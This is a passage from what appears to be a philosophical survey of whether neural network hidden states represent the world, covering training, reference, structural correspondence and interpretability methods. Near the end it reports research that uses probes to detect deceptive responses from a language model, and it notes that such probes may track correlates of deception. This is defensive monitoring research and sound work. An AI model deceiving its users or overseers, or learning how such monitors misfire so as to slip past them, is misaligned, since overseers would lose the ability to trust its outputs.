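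Language models raise the same problem. A hidden state might be active for "Paris", "the French capital" and "the city where the Louvre is". That would show that it doesn't represent a single token, but it could still represent either the city or text about the city, and the second is a property of the input. If we steer the model with this state and it writes about the Seine, that output is text too. The state's correlations and uses therefore fit both interpretations.

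### What neuroscientists accept as evidence

According to Poldrack's *The physics of representation* (2020), neuroscientists usually support such claims by looking for the features that make a neuron fire most strongly and selectively, and they often take those features to be what the neuron represents. In Harding's terms, this is evidence of Information alone, since it doesn't show what the rest of the brain does with the firing.

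Poldrack recognises that tuning does not settle what a state represents. A photograph of a landscape on a computer screen strongly activates the primary visual cortex. If that were all we knew, we could not tell whether the area detects landscapes, edges, or images on computer screens. Neuroscientists narrow the options by breaking the stimulus into simpler parts, as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did when they tested individual cells with lines of different widths and orientations.

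A long dispute about an area in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, is close to a real case of the disjunction problem. In 1997, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues proposed that the area specialises in faces, because it responds more strongly to faces than to other objects. Isabel Gauthier and colleagues later found that it also responded when car experts looked at cars and birdwatchers looked at birds. Nearly everybody is an expert on faces, so a strong response to faces fits both "face" and "thing the viewer is expert at telling apart". Statistical models can estimate how much each of several correlated features contributes to a neuron's activity but, as Poldrack notes, only for the features researchers include.

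If tuning is enough for a claim about what the fusiform gyrus represents, a good probe seems enough for a claim about a network, but the work of Lehky and Sejnowski is a reason to require stronger evidence for both. Neuroscientists can intervene too. In 1990, Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome stimulated small groups of neurons that respond to a particular direction of motion, and monkeys then more often reported seeing motion in that direction. However, an electrode activates many cells at once, and the experimenters couldn't check that the rest of the brain stayed the same.

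In a network, a researcher can record every activation, run the same input twice, change one direction in a hidden state and follow the effects through every later layer. She can train probes for dozens of other properties with little compute to see whether the intervention disturbed them. She can also give the network a hidden state for an Othello board that could never occur, which would be extremely difficult with a brain. So the evidence that a network uses a hidden state can be much better than the evidence that a brain uses the firing of a cell.

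The evidence for distal content is often better in animals, because they act on the objects themselves. A monkey that misjudges the distance to a grape misses it, and we can explain the failure by the difference between the estimated and actual distance. With an image classifier or Othello-GPT, researchers measure effects only on a label or a token. The delivery robot is more like the monkey, since the depth network's output determines when it brakes, and whether it stops in time depends on where the wall is.

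## Can training connect hidden states to the world?

Training gives a depth network some connection to walls, whether or not anyone installs it in a robot. Engineers measure the distances to real surfaces and adjust the weights until the outputs agree with the measurements. Many philosophers think this kind of history helps ground content. On their view, states in an animal's visual system represent edges because evolution and learning shaped them through interactions with actual edges.

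For most of its training, a language model receives text that people wrote, and its outputs are scored against more of that text. An image classifier is trained on photographs and labels, which people also made. Philosophers have suggested three ways in which the hidden states of such networks might still represent the world. Training might select the states because they track the world, the states might inherit reference from the people who wrote the text, or relations among the states might mirror relations among things in the world.

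### What gradient descent keeps

A state's selected function is the effect for which evolution, learning or training kept it. Nicholas Shea uses this idea to define success in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). As Iwan Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models*, Shea counts an outcome as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or strengthen the system's disposition to behave as it does. Natural selection can strengthen a disposition over many generations. Within one lifetime, a disposition to find food persists by helping to keep the animal alive, and learning reinforces behaviour that turns out well.

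Frogs, for example, snap at small black flying things. They have kept this habit because such things were usually food, and food kept the frogs alive. So a frog that catches a small black pellet has failed. Roughly, a state's content is whatever the state had to track for the behaviour to succeed. If snapping worked because a certain visual state usually occurred when food was in front of the frog, that state represents food, and it misrepresents when a pellet activates it. This also offers an answer to the disjunction problem, since catching pellets did nothing to preserve the habit.

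Gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, could play the part of selection. Engineers choose a loss L, which measures how bad the network's outputs are, and repeatedly change each weight w by the rule

new w = w − η ∂L/∂w.

The derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss would rise if w increased, and η is a small positive number. For example, a hidden unit with activation h might be connected to the output "cat" by a weight w. With the usual loss for this task, the derivative is (p − y)h, where p is the probability the network gives to "cat", and y is 1 if the label is "cat" and 0 if it isn't. If h is 1, p is 0.5 and η is 0.1, a picture labelled "cat" raises w by 0.05, and a picture with another label lowers it by 0.05. If h is 0, w stays the same. Over many pictures, the connection becomes strong if the unit tends to be active on pictures that people have labelled as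 cats.

The connection is strong partly because of what the unit responded to, which is the kind of explanation a selected function requires. There is no population of competing networks, as there would be in evolution, but learning within a single animal doesn't require one either.

But not every hidden state in a trained network has a selected function. Some weights may have hardly changed from their random starting values, and some patterns of activation may be by-products of others that reduced the loss. The final weights alone don't distinguish these cases. To show that training kept a state for a certain effect, a researcher would need copies of the network from different points in its training.

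### What a next-token loss rewards

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text. For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, the loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

where the sum runs over every position t, and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, the position adds 0.11 to the sum. If it gave a probability of 0.1, the position adds 2.3.

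The formula has no term for truth, and it sometimes gives a less truthful model a lower loss. Suppose that, in the training text, "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Canberra" 80 per cent of the time and with "Sydney" 20 per cent of the time. A model that gives those probabilities has an average loss of 0.50 on the next word. A model that gives Canberra 99 per cent and Sydney 1 per cent is more accurate about the capital but has a higher loss, 0.93.

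Williams uses a similar example to separate two tasks. Imagine that Poland has just moved its capital to Kraków, but few people have heard about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails at the task of naming the capital but succeeds at the task of predicting what people write. He argues that next-token training gives a model only the task of prediction, because the loss would never penalize a likely answer for being false.

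This doesn't settle what each hidden state is for, since a part can have a different function from the whole. Williams allows that a model might represent the actual capitals as a step towards predicting text. To continue a story about someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the correct capital and then adjust its answer. It could instead rely directly on which words tend to occur together. Both mechanisms could achieve the same loss, so we can't tell from the loss which one training produced.

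### A network whose weights arose by chance

If history grounds content, a system without a history should have no content. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being. This Swampman would behave like an ordinary person, but neither evolution nor learning would have shaped him.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) construct the same case for a language model. Engineers give an untrained network random weights that happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that this network's hidden states represent nothing. No causal chain connects the states to the world, and training hasn't selected them for anything, so there is no objective basis for calling some of the outputs correct and others mistaken.

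Random weights could easily match trained ones in a small network, though this would never happen in a large one. Take a network that consists of the unit max(0, x₁ − x₂) and a fixed rule that reports an edge when the activation is above 0.5. If an engineer picks each of the unit's two weights at random from −1, 0 and 1, she has a one in nine chance of getting 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Training the unit on photographs with labelled edges could produce the same weights. According to the selected-function account, the trained unit can represent an edge and the untrained one cannot. By Harding's criteria, either both units represent an edge or neither does, because every probe and intervention has the same result on each.

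Internalists regard this as a reason to reject the account. If two networks behave alike and work in the same way, we seem to lose no explanation by describing them alike. Egan could give them the same gloss, provided their states covary with edges when the networks are in use.

Defenders reply that the chance network would soon acquire content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* reports that Shea accepts that a newly formed Swampman would have no settled content, but thinks his states would acquire it as he interacted with his surroundings and learned from the results. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that even brief further training would begin to give the chance network's states functions. But if the network's weights are already the best possible for the task, the derivatives average out to zero and training leaves the weights unchanged. A defender would then have to say that feedback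 can give a state a function just by keeping it in place. That isn't absurd, since natural selection also preserves hearts that have stopped improving.

A network may not need further training to acquire functions. Shea's list of processes that can give a system functions includes contributing to the system's own persistence. If a company keeps running the chance network because it answers customers correctly, and would delete it otherwise, the network's correct answers help explain why it still exists.

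On this account, a copied network still has content. The copy has its particular weights *because* training produced them in the original, so it shares the original's history. Coelho Mollo and Millière add an intermediate case in which next-token training happens to produce the same weights that another model reached only after further training on human preferences. They think the model trained only on next-token prediction would share only the content that such training can ground.

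### The argument that language models refer

Like earlier versions, the 2026 version of their paper addresses a question Stevan Harnad raised in 1990: how could a computer's symbols be about anything if the computer can only relate them to other symbols? If you tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone, you would look up one string of characters and find only more characters. Language models compute with vectors, but they seem to face the same difficulty.

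Bender and Koller used a story about an octopus to illustrate their claim that a system can't learn meaning from form alone. Two people on separate islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts in and answers one of the islanders itself. It may send a sensible reply about coconuts, but it has no way to connect the signal with coconuts.

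Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish several kinds of grounding, including links between words and sensory images, and agreement between speakers about what they mean. They argue that only *referential grounding*, which connects a representation to the thing in the world that it is about, solves Harnad's problem. In the published paper, they set two conditions for it. A hidden state must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and it must have a history of selection that gives it the function of carrying that information. They claim that language models can meet both conditions without cameras or bodies, but they do not claim that the models understand language or are conscious.

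Text can supply the causal relations indirectly. People write about the world after perceiving it and acting in it, so the statistics of their text carry information about it. Hardly anyone has handled enriched uranium, but people can think and talk about it because others have told them about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as another link in this chain of testimony. But Williams points out that people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or false, so the word "coconut" isn't a very good sign that a coconut is present.

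It is harder to show that training selected hidden states for carrying this information. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue mainly from the training that developers do after next-token prediction. In preference tuning, people compare pairs of answers and the developers adjust the weights to make the preferred answers more likely. If people prefer the more accurate answer, tuning will make the model more likely to answer "Canberra" rather than "Sydney", even beyond 80 per cent. Tuning keeps a hidden state that helps to produce "Canberra" because the state carries information about the actual capital, so its success depends on a fact about Australia. The model can still make mistakes, because the state needs only to have the *function* of tracking the capital and might not always perform it.

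The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd if tuning, a marginal procedure, made the difference between a model that refers and one that doesn't, since tuning isn't why language models are so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters. Simple animals have states with content, and a complex system might produce impressive outputs without any. Many body parts also acquired a new function late, such as feathers, which probably kept animals warm before they helped with flight.

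A more serious difficulty is that judges can reward only what they *believe* to be accurate. If most of them think that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, tuning will favour hidden states that help the model say so, because those states match the judges' opinion rather than the facts. A defender can answer that on most questions the judges are right because they have checked, so the facts still help to explain their preferences. This is plausible for capital cities, but less so for subjects on which the judges share a mistake. The difficulty is smaller when developers run the code a model writes and reward the model if the code passes tests, because the reward then depends on what the program does.

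Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that next-token training can be enough to connect hidden states to the world in some domains. People can express one fact in many ways. A model that memorised 1,000 wordings for each of 200 facts would store 200,000 sentences, whereas one that stored the facts and wordings separately would need only 1,200 items. Training should therefore favour hidden states that track the facts behind the text. Their best example is Othello-GPT, whose hidden states track the board because doing so helps predict legal moves.

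But most text reflects its writers' beliefs and inventions as well as the facts, so learning to predict it would also lead a model to keep track of Sherlock Holmes's address. Othello is unusual because the rules determine which moves appear in the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that next-token training probably grounds content only in limited domains.

Their account also implies that cameras and bodies don't automatically give a model referential grounding. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, is a poor candidate because its training rewarded only correct matches. SayCan uses a language model to break instructions into steps for a robot, but its developers didn't adjust the language model based on the results of the robot's actions, so the robot adds nothing to what the language model's states represent. Systems such as RT-2 are better candidates because their developers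 trained a single model to turn images and instructions into movements that achieve a goal. In a post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that this kind of training selects some states because they help the system choose successful actions.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters here but does not accept the argument, and maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

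### Reference inherited from other speakers

Mandelkern and Linzen's argument relies on Kripke's account of names, on which a name's reference passes from speaker to speaker, and it doesn't require training to select anything. Many people know of Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind discovered first. Kripke holds that these people are still talking about Peano when they use his name, because they got it from others in a chain that leads back to him. If the name referred to whoever fits what they believe, they would be talking about Dedekind.

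An ant that happened to trace the letters "Peano" in the sand would not refer to anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model differs from the ant because the text it learned from has a history of people using the name to refer to Peano. The model's own uses of the name may continue that history.

Kripke adds that when we learn a name, we must intend to use it for the same thing as the people we learned it from. Someone who calls a pet aardvark "Napoleon" doesn't refer to the emperor. This condition may cause trouble for the argument, because it is unclear whether a language model has any such intention. A defender of the argument must either attribute one to the model or show that something weaker is enough.

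Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy replied from an internalist position in 2024. They accept the conclusion for a narrow class of expressions, such as proper names, but warn against extending it to words in general. Internalists about language often follow Chomsky, who doubts that most words simply stand for things. If two people each borrow a copy of *War and Peace* from a library, they have borrowed the same book in one sense and different books in another. If "book" doesn't refer to any single thing, a chain of earlier speakers can't connect the word to its referent.

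Even if a model's words refer, its hidden states may not. The word "Leeds" in a printed timetable refers to Leeds, although nothing inside the paper represents the city. The word belongs to a public language, but no community has ever used a direction in a model's activation space to talk about Leeds. A network trained from different random weights would probably use a different direction. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument avoids this gap because it starts with the hidden states. They try to show that those states have content, and then say that outputs are meaningful because the states help produce them.

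Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue in *Making AI Intelligible* that we should explain the content of AI systems with externalist theories, but that existing ones rely too heavily on features peculiar to humans. They propose making these theories more abstract by keeping the role of history and dropping what only humans have. To choose between the resulting theories, they suggest, roughly, favouring the account of content that lets interpreters gain the most knowledge.

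Cappelen and Dever's main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that gives a woman called Lucie a credit score of 550. Its programmers trained it on millions of past cases to match human assessors' scores. Cappelen and Dever start from the idea that its outputs are about credit risk because of this training. The same program could have learned to estimate people's political affiliation if it had been trained on different data.

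Whether SmartCredit's score for Lucie is accurate can depend on whether its content comes from selected function or inherited reference. Suppose the assessors gave unfairly low scores to everyone from Lucie's district. Training rewarded the network for matching their scores, so its selected function might be to predict what an assessor would say. Her score of 550 would then be accurate. But the assessors used scores to describe people's creditworthiness, and if SmartCredit inherits that subject from them, 550 is the wrong score for Lucie.

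Lucie also points to a unit in the middle of the network and asks what its output, 13,483, means. The bank answers that it means nothing by itself and is only part of a long calculation. Nobody ever used that number to talk about anything, so it can't inherit reference as directly as the score can. A hidden state might instead be about whatever supplied most of the information that shaped it, much as a person's mental file on Peano might be about Peano even if it contains errors. That could work for a state that is active whenever a text concerns Peano, but it is less promising for a state that combines income, age and a hundred other things, which would need a different kind of grounding.

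### Correspondences that a network exploits

A structural correspondence is a mapping under which a relation among vehicles mirrors a relation among the things represented. Newman's problem is that such mappings are too easy to find, so most defenders of this approach also require the system to *exploit* the correspondence. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus are a standard example. Each is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to excite each other strongly. In some models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal. If these models are right, the rat succeeds because the pattern of connections matches the layout of its surroundings.

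Williams divides exploitation into two requirements. First, the system's processing must be sensitive to the relation R. Neurons may differ slightly in colour, for instance, but their colours represent nothing, because nothing in the brain responds to them. Second, the system's success must depend on how closely R matches S. Distances between points in a frog's neural activity might happen to match distances between asteroids, but that wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

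There is some evidence that language models meet the sensitivity requirement. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that models answering questions about capitals add a particular vector to the hidden state in certain layers, which changes the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model was processing "China", it favoured "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so adding this vector can't be the whole mechanism. But the successful cases suggest that later processing depends on the *offset* between a country's vector and its capital's.

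In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for a larger structure. They gave Llama 2 models the names of nearly 40,000 places around the world and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the hidden states. With the largest model, the probes accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in location among places they hadn't been trained on. The figure was about 86 per cent for places in the United States and 36 per cent for places in New York City. Plotting the probes' outputs gives a recognisable map of the world.

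The map may be a side effect of the model using only the statistics of text. People often mention neighbouring towns together, so those statistics also correspond to geography. Williams raises the same possibility for a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, which found that relations among models' vectors for colour words partly matched relations among the colours themselves.

Williams proposes an experiment to decide between these explanations by adjusting the two correspondences separately. It requires cases where the two differ. For example, "Australia" may occur with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". A researcher could alter the hidden states in some layer so that their relations match the actual capitals more closely, and then alter them to match the statistics of the text. If the first change improves the model's performance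 more, the model exploits the correspondence with the world.

"Performance" has to mean success at the task the model was trained to do. If a model has had only next-token training, Williams would measure whether it predicts text better. If it has also been preference-tuned for accuracy, he would measure whether its answers are true. He thinks tuned models are more likely to exploit correspondences with the world, but he doesn't think next-token training rules this out.

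An experiment by Chen and colleagues in 2023 came close to this design. They used probes for latitude and longitude to push hidden states towards or away from a city's real location, then asked the model which country the city was in. Pushing the states away made the answers much worse, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. Williams's reservations are that the researchers should have scored predictions instead of truth, because the models had only next-token training, and that they didn't compare the effect with that of disturbing the statistics of place names.

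Similarity between networks can't replace such experiments. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which large networks come to organise their inputs in similar ways because they are all approximating one underlying reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* objects that a structure shared by two networks doesn't settle what that structure represents. It also cites Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that much of the similarity disappeared once they corrected for the greater number of chance matches in larger networks.

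### Predicting orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems in which planets moved according to Newton's laws, so the structure behind the data was known exactly. The transformer learned to predict the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the model a little further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a simple formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The formulas they found looked nothing like this, and differed across all five samples of solar systems.

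A simple orbit shows how a network could predict positions without using forces. Suppose a planet moves around a circle in steps of 60 degrees, and we record only its horizontal position. Each position is then the previous one minus the one before that. Starting from 1 and 0.5, the rule gives −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5 and then 1 again, which is correct for the whole orbit. The rule has no term for mass, force or the sun. The simulated orbits were more complicated, but a collection of such rules might have been enough to predict them.

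The result counts against the idea that good prediction always leads a network to represent the deepest causes of its data. It is weaker evidence about what the hidden states do represent, because further training tests what a network learns easily from new examples, and a network might carry information that it doesn't readily apply to a new task. The states may still represent positions, which the network needed for its original task. If selection grounds content, we should expect hidden states to represent what the task required, which need not include the deepest causes.

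### Three ways to carry the theories over

*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, an abstract for the 2026 ESPP conference, sets out three options: our best theories of representation in animals might apply to current AI systems as they stand, they might need important changes, or AI systems might need substantially different theories.

According to the abstract, the first option is unpromising. Most current systems have no direct causal relations with the world and learn from texts and photographs that people produced. They also haven't undergone natural selection, and it is unclear whether their training counts as the right kind of learning. These objections are strongest for language models and weaker for a depth network trained on measured distances or a robot trained on the results of its movements, so the answer may differ between networks.

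To apply the theories with changes, we would have to accept causal relations that always pass through people, and selection by training instead of evolution. Coelho Mollo and Millière try to do this. According to the abstract, the option is plausible but unfinished, because its defenders still have to show that training selects hidden states for tracking the world and not merely for tracking how people represent it. The judges who believe in the view from the Moon are an example of this problem.

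A new theory would avoid treating networks as if they were biological systems. Coelho Mollo and Millière take this option seriously because networks with unfamiliar histories might represent features of the world for which we have no concepts. They think any such theory should still distinguish content from correlation, explain how error is possible, identify the vehicles and help predict the results of interventions. However, if the new theory also appeals to information and selection, it may be a revision of the old one. If it appeals to neither, researchers will have less reason to assume that methods from cognitive science work on networks.

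The abstract suggests that if the attempt to adapt existing theories fails, a language model's hidden states would represent only how certain groups of people represent the world. A state that helped produce "Sydney" as the capital of Australia could then be accurate if enough people had made the same mistake.

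## How reliable are claims that a state represents something?

Arguments about training rest on the assumption that researchers can tell which hidden states a network has and what those states do. Studies since 2025 have tested this assumption. Most of them are relevant to the third step of the argument from analogy, the premise that hidden states meet the conditions under which cognitive scientists attribute content. Finding a representation is weak evidence for that premise if the method would find one in almost any network.

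### Several explanations of one network

Suppose a network computes XOR with two hidden units:

u = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

v = max(0, 2(x₁ + x₂) − 1)

output = 3u − 2v.

| Inputs equal to 1 | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Two researchers can explain the same network differently, with both explanations fitting every activation and every output. One counts u as active above 0.5 and v as active above 2, and concludes that u computes OR, v computes AND, and the network outputs 1 for "OR but not AND". The other counts u as active above 1.5 and v as active above 0.5, and concludes that u computes AND and v computes OR.

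An intervention can decide between the two accounts. Suppose we run the network with both inputs at 0 but set v to 1, its value when one input is 1. On her account v is still inactive, so the output should stay at 0. On his account v has switched OR on, so the output should change to 1. The output is −2, which counts as 0 if only values above 0.5 count as 1, so his account is wrong. Researchers call this an interchange intervention because it inserts a value from one run of the network into another. Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of such interventions on which the network and the proposed algorithm agree, and it is 100 per cent for her account.

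But a perfect score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to list all its circuits and run each one alone. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly and, for each circuit, an average of about 536 ways to label its units as logic gates consistently with their activations. They also took two candidate algorithms, searched for places in the network where each might be, and found 159 mappings that passed every interchange intervention, with some for each algorithm.

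The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

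These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, since Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they disagree only about vehicles, placing the same algorithm in different units. But other explanations on their list involve different algorithms, which is a problem for all three views of content. Even Egan, who treats talk of edges as a gloss, includes the algorithm in the theory proper.

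Méloux and colleagues consider accepting several explanations of a network, provided that each helps people predict and control it. They point out that two formulations of classical mechanics posit different things but make the same predictions. If we want a single explanation, choosing the simplest circuit won't reliably produce one. They think it would help to require an explanation to account for all of the network's states, including those outside the circuit.

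Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more optimistic in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that a network's own computations contain a unique explanation of its behaviour, and that a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it reproduces the network's activations layer by layer. This standard would exclude many circuits that merely give the right output. It helps less in choosing between two interpretations of the same activations.

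### When the mapping does the work

Interchange interventions usually need an *alignment map*, which converts hidden states into the variables of the proposed algorithm and back. In the network above, the map was simple because each variable had its own unit. More often, researchers look for directions in activation space, so they use a linear map, such as a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under certain assumptions any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that performs it.

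The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different hidden states, and that every output is reachable from some hidden state in each layer. A small case shows why these are enough. Suppose the first layer of a network computes

h = x₁ + 2x₂,

which gives 0, 1, 2 or 3 for the four possible pairs of inputs, and the later layers turn these into the right answers for XOR. The first layer has only given each pair of inputs a code number. But we can write a table that translates 0 as "OR off, AND off", 1 and 2 as "OR on, AND off", and 3 as "both on". To intervene on AND, we use another table to look up a hidden state from which the later layers will give the output that our algorithm predicts. The intervention then succeeds every time, because we chose the hidden state to make it succeed. A different pair of tables would work just as well for a different algorithm.

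Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, a language model reads a sentence in which, for example, Kristi and Juana find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, and the model must predict "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order of the names and then chooses one. Of the models they tested, only those with at least 160 million parameters learned the task. Yet a flexible nonlinear map aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with untrained models of every size, including the small ones that never learn the task.

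An untrained model has no mechanism for this task for the map to discover, so the map must be supplying much of the algorithm. This weakens the evidence that a network *uses* information, as Harding's second criterion requires. Interventions that access the hidden state through a powerful map therefore have the same problem as probes, although they were supposed to provide better evidence of use.

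The theorem doesn't apply if the map must be linear. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues followed through training, linear maps reached near-perfect accuracy only at the end, and their accuracy roughly tracked the model's. But allowing only linear maps means assuming that the network encodes information linearly, and some evidence suggests that networks don't always do so. Even linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself.

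Testing the map on new material is a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained their nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. A map that follows the network's own mechanism should work wherever that mechanism does, unlike a lookup table, which covers only the inputs it contains. Researchers can also report the result for an untrained copy of the network, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT, to show how much the method finds in a network that has learned nothing.

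### Features that depend on the autoencoder

With XOR, the researchers knew which variables to look for. For a large language model nobody has such a list, and since 2023 many researchers have used sparse autoencoders to produce one. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early example. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Leaving out constant terms, the version in *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) is

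z = max(0, Eh), ĥ = Dz.

The matrix E turns the hidden state h into a longer list of numbers z, and the matrix D turns z into ĥ, an approximation of h. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ, with all but the k largest entries of z set to zero. Each entry of z is a *feature*, and the corresponding column of D is its direction.

The right length for the list isn't obvious. Suppose a network represents "red" by the direction (1, 0) and "square" by (0, 1), so a red square produces the hidden state (1, 1). An autoencoder with two features can write this as one unit of red plus one of square. With a third feature for red squares, (1, 1), it can write the same state using one active feature instead of two. Both descriptions are exact. In a related effect called *feature splitting*, a longer list divides a feature into more specific ones. Williams and colleagues observe that researchers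 often treat splitting as a fault because they assume that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists don't assume this about an animal, which they may divide into organs, cells or molecules depending on what they are trying to explain.

That defence works for differences in detail, but two autoencoders can also learn different features at the same level of detail. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and the same text, changing only the random starting values. In one case, autoencoders with 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of them. The overlap varied with the type of autoencoder, but features failed to match in three language models and on two datasets. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up activation space, not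 a complete list of what the model uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that an autoencoder can function well even if its features are not reproducible.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the best reply so far in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another autoencoder and compared the stable features with the unstable ones. The stable features accounted for most of the autoencoder's ability to reconstruct hidden states and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text.

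They also found that an unstable feature can belong to a stable *group*. Two autoencoders may choose different directions within the same small region of activation space, just as two people can describe every position on a map with different pairs of directions, one using north and east and the other north-east and south-east. If so, the region is a better candidate for the vehicle than any feature in it. A researcher could still say that the region carries information about a subject, but would have less reason to give each direction its own label.

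*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that the usual automatic scores for features don't separate trained language models from ones with random weights. A random network still gives different words different hidden states, so an autoencoder can find a direction that is active mainly for "bridge". The label "bridge" would then be accurate, but it wouldn't describe anything the network has learned to do.

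This result bears on the second step of the argument from analogy, which concerns what warrants attributing content. Someone who relies on good labels alone would have to say that random networks represent bridges too. An externalist who appeals to training can easily exclude these networks, and Egan can exclude them because their states don't help with any task.

### Probes for truth and belief

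Researchers especially want to know whether a model represents a sentence as true, because they could then compare that representation with the model's output. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier to distinguish true sentences from false ones using a language model's hidden states. Later that year, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested the classifier on simple negations in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, and it did poorly. A classifier that detected truth should label "Paris is not in France" false if it labels "Paris is in France" true, so this one had probably learned something that only correlated with truth in its training sentences.

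Levinstein and Herrmann also criticised a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It looks for a probe p that gives a sentence s and its negation opposite scores, by minimising

(p(s) + p(¬s) − 1)² + min(p(s), p(¬s))².

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. A perfect truth detector would therefore have a loss of zero. A detector for what most people would say would too, if people accept exactly one sentence of each pair, so we can't use the loss to distinguish the two.

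Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation for the trouble with negation in 2024. They argued that truth affects hidden states along two directions, one of which reverses its meaning in negated sentences. With made-up numbers, the states might look like this:

| Sentence | Hidden state | Projection onto (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | (1, 2) | 5 |
| False, affirmative | (−1, −2) | −5 |
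| True, negated | (1, −2) | −3 |
| False, negated | (−1, 2) | 3 |

A probe trained only on affirmative sentences will use the direction (1, 2), because that best separates the true ones from the false ones, but it will then get every negated sentence wrong. A probe trained on both kinds can use the first number alone and get them all right. So the early failures showed only that those probes hadn't found a general representation of truth, not that the models lack one.

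In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein suggested four standards for deciding whether a state is like a belief. *Accuracy* requires the state to be mostly right on subjects the model has information about. *Coherence* requires it to respect logical relations, such as the one between a sentence and its negation. *Uniformity* requires the same kind of state to represent truth across subjects, and *use* requires the model's outputs to depend on the state. These go beyond Harding's criteria because beliefs, unlike the states of an edge detector, have to be consistent with each other. Uniformity is perhaps too strict. A model that stored geography and chemistry in different formats might still have beliefs about both, although no single probe could read them.

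In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, trained linear probes to detect when Llama 3.3 70B was being deceptive. They set the threshold so that the probes flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses. At that threshold, the probes caught between 95 and 99 per cent of the deceptive responses in their tests. The researchers considered this promising but not yet good enough for a robust defence.

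Even a very accurate deception probe may not be detecting deception itself. In most tests, deceptive responses also differ from honest ones in other ways, such as concerning secrecy, describing wrongdoing, or following an instruction to play a dishonest character. A probe that responds to one of these features will score well on such tests but may misclassify an honest conversation about fraud. This is a practical form of the disjunction problem, and researchers can reduce it by designing pairs of responses that differ only in whether they are deceptive.

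### Asking the model what it represents

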